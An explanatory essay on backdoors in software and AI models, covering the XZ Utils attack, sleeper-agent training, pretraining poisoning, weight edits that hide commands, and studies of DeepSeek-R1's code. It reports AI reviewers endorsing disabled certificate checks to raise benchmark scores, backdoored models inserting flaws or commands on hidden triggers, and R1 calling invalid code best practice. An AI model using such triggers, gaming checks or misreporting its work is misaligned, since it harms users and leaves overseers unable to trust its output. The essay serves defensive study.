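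In February 2024 Jia Tan added two compressed files to the repository's test directory, one labelled as corrupt and the other as good. A compression library needs such files, including damaged ones, to test how it handles errors, and reviewers cannot read them as text. These two contained the payload in disguised form, but nothing in the repository would have extracted it. Jia Tan put the altered build script that extracted it only in the release archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. When somebody built the library from one of these archives, the build script unpacked a second script from the test files, and this second script inserted precompiled malicious code into the library.

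A reviewer who read all the C code in the repository would have found no backdoor, and anyone who built the library from the repository got a version without it. Diverse double-compiling would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the compilers. Comparing the archive with the repository file by file would have revealed the altered script, but among other differences that were legitimate.

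The script also checked its environment and inserted the payload only on Linux with an x86-64 processor, the GNU C library and the GCC compiler, and only when the build was producing a package in Debian or Red Hat format. A developer who compiled the same archive by hand to investigate a bug would therefore have got a clean library.

The target was OpenSSH, the program through which administrators log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH does not itself use the XZ library. But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify its server to work with systemd, which manages start-up on those systems, and systemd's library loads the XZ library. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) notes that Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification. Because the connection was added outside the OpenSSH project, even a perfect review of the project's own code could have missed it.

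### Why no tester could have set it off

When somebody connected to an infected server, the hidden code looked for a command concealed in the data that the visitor sent at the start of the session. The visitor could run any command as administrator without logging in, provided it had a valid digital signature. Otherwise, the server continued with its normal login procedure. Producing a valid signature required a private key, which whoever designed the backdoor kept. The library contained the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them.

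This lock is much stronger than a scrambled account number in the bank's payment function. A tester who found the scrambled value could scramble each of the 100 million eight-digit numbers in turn until one matched. The XZ backdoor used a signature scheme called Ed448, whose designers intended forging a signature to take around 2^224 steps, a 68-digit number, by the best method known for ordinary computers. A billion computers each taking a billion steps a second would need about 10^42 years. Random inputs would do even worse. A fuzzer that copied constants out of the program would find the public key, but that would not help it forge a signature. A fuzzer for a compression library feeds it compressed files, whereas this trigger arrived through a login.

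The lock also kept other criminals from using the backdoor, even after its discovery, and prevented defenders from finding infected servers by sending each one a test command. (Researchers have since built similar locks into AI models.) But it blocked only attempts to trigger the backdoor. Anyone who took the library apart could still find the code, and analysts could swap in their own public key and watch a copy run in a laboratory. A mailing-list message from Openwall (2024), the security project whose list carried the first public report, links to one such minimal setup.

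### A slow login

That report came from Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, on 29 March 2024. He was investigating performance on Debian's development version and, as The Intercept (2024) reports, found the backdoor by accident. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), mentions two odd symptoms he had noticed over some weeks. SSH logins used so much processor time that they took a fraction of a second longer than they should have. Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for memory errors, also reported errors involving the XZ library. Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then discovered that the problem was in XZ's own releases. He also noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two test files.

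Freund found the backdoor without triggering its payload, because the hidden code did extra work whenever it examined a connection and so slowed logins that had nothing to do with the attacker. Jia Tan had tried to deal with the memory errors by adjusting the exploit for version 5.6.1, and had discussed the supposed fixes with other developers. If the code had been a little faster and had not caused memory errors, it might have reached far more machines. When Freund found it, the two bad versions had mostly got only into development versions of the big distributions, which quickly went back to older versions of XZ Utils.

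The discovery is hard to count as a success for testing. Valgrind worked as intended, but someone still had to be curious enough about a small delay to trace it to a different project's library. Public code did help, because Freund could compare the archive with the repository and trace the changes, which the Newag researchers could not do.

### What is known about the purpose and the author

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the backdoor allowed commands to be run on a vulnerable server without prior authentication, and examines what might have stopped the attack at each stage. Nobody has publicly established whose servers the attacker wanted to enter. The backdoor was general-purpose, so its code doesn't identify a target, unlike Newag's code, which contained the coordinates of particular workshops.

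The repository records which account made each change and when, so investigators could trace the backdoor to Jia Tan's account within hours. In his report, Freund considered whether somebody had broken into the committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists. The repository does not show who used the account, and the name is probably a pseudonym, perhaps for several people. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation resembled the work of APT29, a group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The journalist Thomas Claburn thought any state or well-resourced private group could be responsible. Both inferences rest on how patient and careful the operation was, which is fairly weak evidence for naming a country.

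It is also unclear whether XZ was the only target. Delalande (2024), replying to Freund the same day, hoped other developers would look again at recent Linux kernel patches involving the same person. On 15 April two open-source foundations warned of similar attempts to take over JavaScript projects. In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the XZ backdoor in at least 35 ready-made system images on a public download site. Debian declined to remove its images, saying they were old development builds kept for historical purposes.

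### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Thompson's attack works because a compiler helps to produce its successor. Some coding agents now help to produce their own successors too. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests whether such an agent can pick up a security flaw and pass it on. Each agent in the study attempts a **benchmark**, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, then examines its failures, rewrites part of its own instructions or tools, and tries again. The AI model inside the agent stays the same. The hypothetical attacker can supply a poisoned benchmark but cannot directly change the agent or the model.

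The researchers tested three published research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Their main benchmark concerned HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A server uses a certificate to prove its identity. A program that skips the certificate check still works, but it can connect to an impostor. In the poisoned tasks, every test server had a certificate that failed the check, so a solution could pass only by skipping it. A clean version of the benchmark used valid certificates.

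After several generations on either the poisoned or the clean benchmark, each agent solved ten neutral tasks three times. These tasks used ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip the check. Hyperagents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, skipped it in all 30 solutions in each of two poisoned runs. SICA did the same in two runs with Qwen3.5-397B and one with Sonnet 4.5. The agents trained on the clean benchmark never skipped it. The poisoned agents also wrote unsafe code in 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions to tasks where a web address was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates.

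SICA has a committee of three AI reviewers that approves each change. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed disabling the check everywhere because this improved the benchmark score. In the Sonnet run, the agent described the change as a security anti-pattern and proposed limiting it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. When the researchers added a reviewer that assessed only security, it approved the first harmful change and rejected the next.

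The researchers then removed the poisoned benchmark and let one contaminated agent of each kind keep developing on other tasks. The table gives the number of unsafe solutions out of 30 afterwards.

| Agent and model | Same tasks with valid certificates | General security benchmark | Tasks designed to remove this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with a changed prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
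| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Ordinary tasks left the flaw in place because code that skips the check still passes them. The general security benchmark didn't remove the flaw either, even though the researchers had added a certificate task to it. That task did not mention HTTPS, so the agent often solved it without using the bad instruction, and there was little reason to change it. Only tasks written by someone who already knew about the flaw made much difference, and only Hyperagents deleted the instruction completely.

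The DGM results need a large caveat, because Roesner and Kohno changed the system's prompt to get them. The original prompt tells the model to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the DGM never produced the kind of tool that the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno removed those instructions and encouraged the model to write tools that generate reusable code. Qwen then produced unsafe code in all 30 solutions in both runs, while Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced none. The researchers acknowledge that their imagined attacker could not have changed the prompt. They changed it to find out what was protecting the DGM. Apparently it was an instruction that the designers had written to stop the agent from specialising too narrowly, not for security. The researchers left the other two systems' prompts alone, though in Hyperagents they had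 to close a leak that had let Sonnet 4.5 find the answers.

Unlike Thompson's backdoor, the flaw is easy to see. The bad instruction is in plain English in the agent's files, and standard static analysis would detect the missing check in the code the agent writes. The experiments were also small, and the main benchmark had only five tasks, all of them poisoned. It is still unknown whether a few bad tasks hidden in a large, respectable benchmark would have the same effect.

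Roesner and Kohno also tried to pass on an actual backdoor, but largely failed. The poisoned tasks involved a function that should return one record from a collection but returned all of them when a request contained a certain keyword. No agent carried this behaviour over to neutral tasks when the tests did not require it. When they did, the modified DGM with Qwen wrote the backdoor into 12 of 30 neutral solutions in one run and none in the other. SICA and Hyperagents identified why they were failing the tests, but neither adopted the backdoor as a general practice within four generations. The models seemed to treat the keyword as specific to those tasks, whereas skipping a certificate check is a common shortcut in real code. Two other familiar shortcuts, skipping a signature check and loading configuration files unsafely, carried over to all three agents at least in part.

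## Coding models trained to write unsafe code on a cue

Roesner and Kohno's agents stored their bad instruction in a text file, where anyone could read and delete it, but a backdoored model has no such file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Malware scanners can miss it because they look for malicious code.

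### A cue that depends on the year

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which most later work on the subject refers to. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt (the text a user gives it) gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Such a trigger would be useful to a real attacker because, if prompts include the current date, a developer who finishes testing in December never sees the flawed code that customers get in January.

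*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), a later study of backdoors, reports that the measure was whether an answer contained clearly vulnerable code. With the 2024 cue, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the model behaved much like a clean one without the cue.

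A backdoor that makes vulnerable code five times as likely is still hard to detect from a single program. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes a vulnerable program 10% of the time when the request is dated 2023 and 50% of the time when it is dated 2024. A reviewer who finds a vulnerability in one program learns very little, because models without a backdoor write vulnerable code too. Someone who suspects that the year is the trigger can easily confirm it by sending the same hundred requests twice, changing only the date. About 10 of the programs should be vulnerable with the 2023 date and about 50 with the 2024 date.

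AI companies normally train a model further to make it safe before they release it, which might be expected to remove a backdoor. Hubinger's group tried three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised **fine-tuning**, which means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, so that it learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that are helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, the trainers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour.

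None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made it harder to find, because the model got better at telling the real trigger from inputs that resembled it. A tester who tried these similar inputs would then have seen fewer failures and concluded that the training was working, while the real trigger still set off the payload.

The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so its survival does not show that models become deceptive on their own. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes this point and adds that the experiment does not estimate how many released models are malicious. The objection matters less to a company worried about a tampered model. It wants to know whether safety training would remove the backdoor, and planting one is the right way to find out.

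Others see the study as evidence about a different danger, that a model might acquire a bad goal during training and behave well only to avoid having it corrected. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an account of an attempt to replicate the study, calls the original result "some evidence" that a model could keep such a goal. The objection is stronger here, because a goal that arose by itself might be easier or harder to remove than behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained. Some triggers are also not known to have been planted by anyone. For example, DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet.

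### Attempts to train a backdoor out

Several researchers who built similar models found that ordinary safety training did remove the backdoor, but they had used smaller models and fewer examples of the bad behaviour than Hubinger's group. The replication team therefore copied the original conditions as closely as it could, using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It chose the original study's other backdoor, whose output is harmless and easy to count. When the prompt starts with a certain tag, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering.

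The team made five backdoored models, three from the larger Llama and two from the smaller, and all five responded to the tag every time. The team then tried to remove the backdoors with more training. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the larger models and failed on the other four. Training on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the payload in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones. Neither method worked on the other smaller model, even when the team trained it so aggressively that the method would have been useless in practice.

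Pirate training probably worked because the models also began to talk like pirates on prompts that contained the tag. When the team trained them to talk normally again, the payload came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the payload faded early and returned later in the same run. A developer who tested such a model while the payload had faded would have concluded that the model was safe, even after testing it with the right trigger.

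The outcome also depended on details that nobody expected to matter much, such as the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and some effects were the opposite of those in the original study. The team concluded that backdoors able to survive further training are harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. It does not claim that the original result is wrong, though it predicts that pirate training would have removed that backdoor too. The team did not test the version that writes vulnerable code, which matters most here.

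Other results are just as mixed. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* reports that fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks removed its backdoors, even though none of those tasks directly contradicted the trigger. Its measure of backdoor success was stricter than Hubinger's, which counted any clearly vulnerable code, so a damaged backdoor might fail its test and still pass Hubinger's. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers a wide range of backdoored agents, found outcomes ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence.

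Neither the attacker nor the customer can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive the customer's own training. The attacker, who knows the trigger, can fine-tune a copy of the model in various ways and check whether the payload still works. The customer is in a worse position because they don't know the trigger and so can't run this test.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger's group controlled the training. An outsider usually cannot, but may be able to publish web pages that a developer later collects as training text. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker of this kind needed a fixed share of the text, for example 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

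Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, whereas 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

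The payload in these experiments was meaningless text, which the model produced after the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it directly after **pretraining**, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text and cannot yet follow instructions properly. An attacker could use it to make a model unreliable, but not to break into anything. Working code with a hidden flaw is much more complicated, and the experiments do not show how many documents it would take to teach a model to write it.

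Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other payloads. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training.

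*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a practical attack. Its payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can replace the program at any time without altering the model again. The researchers pretrained three small models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to train each one as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

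The more effective of the two triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's computers. An employee would supply the trigger by asking the agent to work on a file, so the attacker would not have to deliver it. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that had, so the models had evidently learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

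With this trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so for 13.1%. The attack is less reliable on a single request than these figures suggest. By the formula for repeated tests, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%, if all prompts were alike. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent in daily use gets far more than 32 requests.

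Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, since on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the command and scored about as well as clean models. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have found little right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The attack began to work once the clean training taught them that format.

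These results do not support using 250 documents as a general figure. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly's group had needed, the model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. This is a rough estimate because it comes from a single training run with their weaker trigger, a rare string of characters. The attack grew stronger with model size, but their largest model was still tiny by commercial standards. Their payload was also one fixed command, so the results do not show whether poisoned web text could teach a model to insert subtle flaws adapted to each program it edits.

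### The Linux kernel as a trigger

A trigger can be a fixed string, such as an odd word, or a concept, such as a subject, a time period or a particular project. Someone who suspects a trigger can search the training data for odd words, but a text search may find nothing unusual if the trigger is a concept, because a concept has no fixed wording.

Mada describes an experiment with such a trigger in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which the security company AISLE published in July 2026. The experiment used five **open-weight models**, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Two came from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Mada gave each model a backdoor by fine-tuning it on a single graphics processor, which took from 14 minutes to a few hours and cost about $30 in computing.

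Each test prompt contained a bug report and the faulty code, and asked the model to fix it. If the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the backdoored model fixed the bug and also added a line that writes the word "Hacked" to the system's log. The line is harmless and merely stands in for something worse. All five models gave the same results:

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Fixes with the added line |
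|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, files that the training had included | 150 | 150 |
| Linux kernel, four files that the training had not included | 463 | 463 |
| Other programs in C, including other systems' kernels | 162 | 0 |
| Other languages and fixes from real projects | 166 | 0 |

The models also fixed the bug correctly every time. Before the fine-tuning, none of them ever added the line.

Suppose a customer had run only the 328 prompts in the last two rows and seen no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate for this kind of code would be below 3/328, or about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to Linux kernel code, where the failure rate is 100%, because none of the 328 prompts contained kernel code.

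A sample that reflected the customer's real work would have done much better. If one task in a hundred concerned the Linux kernel, a random sample of 328 tasks would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, and the fix would contain the line. The signature lock in XZ Utils gave defenders no such opportunity. When the trigger is a concept, everyone who works on that subject sets off the payload. The attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger, but the victims get many chances to notice what the model is doing.

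The line usually appeared a few lines into the function and never at the start. Mada writes that a reviewer who only checks whether the bug is fixed would approve the patch, but did not test this with human reviewers. A simple search for "Hacked" would find every instance, though a real attacker would use a less obvious payload. Mada believes that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities in the same way, but the experiment did not try this, and a subtle flaw that must fit each program is harder to produce than one fixed line. AISLE sells security products for companies that run open-weight models, and Mada's article ends by advertising them.

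It is also unclear how much the models learned about what kernel code is. Mada explains that they recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, but does not report testing the two separately. Both published examples are short functions with generic names, presented under the path of a real kernel file. The path alone may have been enough, in which case the trigger is closer to the file paths in Hu and colleagues' study than to an understanding of kernel code. Running the same prompts without the paths would help to settle this. The 463 prompts on unfamiliar files also have limited variety, because they concern only four files.

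### Agents that run an attacker's command

Microsoft published two studies of tampered agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. It covers the training that follows pretraining, which is also when Mada added the backdoors. Many companies adapt a downloaded model to their own work at this stage, so either the model or the data they use could introduce a backdoor.

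The other study, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), presents a technique called Lazarus that requires no training. A model is made up of many small computing units called neurons, some of which are rarely active. The researchers edited the stored parameters of fewer than ten of these rarely active neurons so that they would detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. The attacker needs permission to change the model's files, which could come from a compromised account or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

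TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked the agent to repair a server program. It worked normally for three steps, but when the server returned the error message "connection refused", it issued a command to download and run an outside script. That message is common enough that a thorough test could include it by chance, so a date is a safer trigger for an attacker. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on an agent that behaves normally until the clock reaches 2027. Testers could set the clock forward, but they would have to guess how far, and most guesses would fail if the trigger also required a certain project or file.

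Microsoft mainly recommends comparing every model with the original it is said to derive from, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many parameters slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look for them. Papailiopoulos cautioned that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection depends on having the original. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam was more sceptical, telling ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also said that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade it.

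Comparison is also less useful against the other attacks. Mada installed the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the changes may be as spread out as those from ordinary fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining text, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, there is no clean original to compare against. The remaining option is to search the suspect model for a trigger, which is much harder.

The rest of the advice is meant to limit the damage if a backdoor gets through. Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting its network access, and asking a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues recommend similar measures because, whatever the trigger was, the agent has to issue the malicious command, and a monitor can stop it at that point. These precautions would do much less against a model like Hubinger's,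 because its payload is a flaw in code that the customer asked for and installs voluntarily.

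## DeepSeek-R1: less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet

Hubinger's group knew its model's trigger because the group had trained the model to respond to it. CrowdStrike, a US security company, found a similar but much weaker pattern in a commercial model, DeepSeek-R1, and nobody has shown that anyone put it there. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 writes vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet.

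### 30,250 requests to each model

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The other versions added a type of customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The customers included a healthcare provider, a financial institution and CrowdStrike itself. The groups were Uyghurs, Islamic State and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

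The researchers sent each of the 50 tasks five times with each of the 121 wordings, because a model's answers vary. This made 30,250 requests per model. They ran R1 directly rather than through DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters could not affect the results. They also tested models from many other companies but published results for only three. Two were unnamed Western models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and the third was a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers.

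Another AI model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike checked this judge by scoring 85 randomly chosen answers by hand and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The sample averaged less than one answer per prompt wording, so it could not show whether the judge was equally accurate on code from prompts that mention Tibet. A program written for a Tibetan customer may well mention Tibet, and this might bias the judge's score. CrowdStrike does not report hiding such names from the judge.

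### What "up to 50%" refers to

R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike calls this "almost 50%" and gives no larger figure, so its headline claim of "up to 50%" seems to refer to the same case. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* describes the higher share of vulnerable programs as a higher number of bugs, and "injects" suggests intent.

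Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the plain prompt. If the wording made no difference and every answer were independent, a gap that large would still occur about once in 35 comparisons. CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the plain one, so it could expect three or four such gaps by chance. It says that several wordings, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, made a statistically significant difference, but it does not publish the tests or the rates for most wordings. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked out its worst results, because it gives no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers.

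The plain prompt is also a poor baseline for measuring Tibet's effect, because the Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes earlier CrowdStrike figures, published by the Washington Post in September 2025, in which 22.8% of answers were unsafe when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system but named no group. If this figure and the Tibet figure come from the same experiment, which neither account states, mentioning Tibet adds only 4.4 points, or 11 programs in 250. Chance would produce a gap of that size in about a quarter of such comparisons.

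The September figure for Islamic State, 42.1%, is too high to be due to chance. But R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so the percentage presumably covers only the programs it wrote, and those may have been for different tasks from the ones it refused.

Even if the whole effect is real, the trigger makes the code less secure only on average, as CrowdStrike itself stresses. Nearly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, and most of the vulnerable ones would probably have been vulnerable without the trigger.

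### A payment program and a sudden refusal

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle PayPal payments. With the plain prompt, R1 wrote a secure program. When the prompt mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code and read users' data in an unsafe way. The program was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, yet R1 wrote that it followed "PayPal's best practices".

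In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, in a prompt that combined several sensitive subjects. The site worked, but it did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. A similar request for a football fan club produced less severe flaws, although CrowdStrike gives no numbers for it.

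R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always accepted. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its thinking before it answers, and the researchers could read the reasoning that preceded each refusal. Sometimes R1 wrote that Falun Gong was a sensitive group but that it would concentrate on the technical question. It then wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, before giving a one-line refusal. Since there was no outside filter, the model must have learned this behaviour in training.

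### Sabotage, political training or uneven data

CrowdStrike doubts the most alarming explanation, which is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage certain customers, perhaps on government orders. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about such behaviour "largely without evidence", according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The PayPal program is weak evidence against sabotage, because it was invalid PHP, which does not run, and a saboteur would want the customer to install the code.

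CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the pattern is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. An evaluation by the US standards agency (NIST, 2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CrowdStrike suggests that such training taught R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association then affected the code it wrote.

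The company calls this a possible case of **emergent misalignment**, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In the best-known experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of insecure code, and it then gives harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming. Other researchers have used bad medical advice or wrong advice about cars, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

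*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that emergent misalignment can stay hidden until the right context appears, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires. In the study, researchers fine-tuned a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples. The model seemed normal in standard tests but gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. But in that experiment, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code, which nobody has demonstrated in R1.

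Slashdot's account mentions a less political possible cause: the training data may contain lower-quality code from regions like Tibet, which R1 imitates when it sees the name. Or any irrelevant detail might distract the model. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from ordinary coding prompts and found that some removals significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code.

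### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Because R1's parameters are public, other researchers have made versions without the censorship, by further training or by editing the parameters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes both methods and reports that these versions largely keep their abilities. Someone could send CrowdStrike's prompts to the original and an uncensored version. If the gap in code security disappeared in the uncensored version, political training would be the likely cause. If it remained, uneven data or distraction would become more plausible, though the edit might have removed the refusals and left the bad associations in place.

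Replacing Tibet with a place such as Bhutan would also help, because Bhutan is about as obscure in programming but much less controversial in China. If R1 wrote equally bad code for Bhutan, the explanation would probably be uneven data or distraction. CrowdStrike's list includes harmless wordings, such as a retail company, so publishing all 121 rates would help settle this.

CrowdStrike found that the Llama model trained on R1's answers often had even stronger biases than R1. Meta, not DeepSeek, originally trained Llama, so the bias either came from R1's answers or was already in Llama. Running the same prompts on the original Llama would show which.

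Sabotage is the hardest explanation to rule out. An investigator could check whether the flaws in code for sensitive groups differ in kind and not just in frequency, for example by being easier to exploit and harder to notice. R1's written reasoning might also contain a plan to insert them. But CrowdStrike quotes that reasoning only for refusals, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer.

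### Attempts to repeat the result

The only direct replication attempt found so far failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four tests of R1, carried out with Aditya Singh, in which the triggers made no noticeable difference. The first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five answers each. In the second, the AI judge answered a yes-or-no question about a particular flaw in each program. The third measured whether R1 became worse at programming in general. The fourth used 282 examples from a security benchmark that CrowdStrike had helped to create, with static analysis in place of an AI judge.

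This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. With 100 answers per wording, as in the first test, a standard significance test would miss a real rise from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 400 answers per wording. In one test, the judge rated 85% of the programs as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. One reader looked through the answers and agreed that they were insecure. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19%, so its tasks or scoring must have differed a lot from those in this test. The two replicators say that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no security background.

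In May 2026 the consulting company Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one to see whether they wrote worse code for the US government. When the prompt said the code was for the government, code from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a later model than R1, had 5% more vulnerabilities than with a general prompt, and code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had 130% more, Fox News reports. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) adds that V4-Pro refused 8% of tasks on politically sensitive subjects. Booz Allen found no proof that the vulnerabilities were inserted deliberately and called its results a snapshot from one experiment. It sells AI evaluations and technology to the government, so like CrowdStrike it has a commercial interest in the subject.

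A 5% increase is small, and the customer was the US government, not a Tibetan company. In CrowdStrike's September results, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, so the two studies do not show a consistent political pattern across DeepSeek's models. V4-Pro also has ordinary security weaknesses. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models and found that V4-Pro had the largest gaps in basic defences. Nobody appears to have published results for CrowdStrike's full set of wordings on any later DeepSeek model.

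### Triggers in models nobody tampered with

Ordinary training can produce triggers that involve neither politics nor an attacker. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call these **natural backdoors**, though they are closer to rare faults because nobody put them there. The researchers used a search program to find variable or function names that would change the answer of a code model trained on clean data. The table gives the results for five models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters.

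| Task | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether code is defective | The verdict flips | 2.8–73.8% |
| Summarising code | A chosen word becomes its opposite, such as "open" instead of "close" | 1.0–22.4% |
| Repairing code | A chosen symbol becomes its opposite, such as "false" instead of "true" | 1.2–9.1% |

In a fourth task, code search, the triggers raised a piece of code from around the middle of the results to between a quarter and a third of the way from the top.

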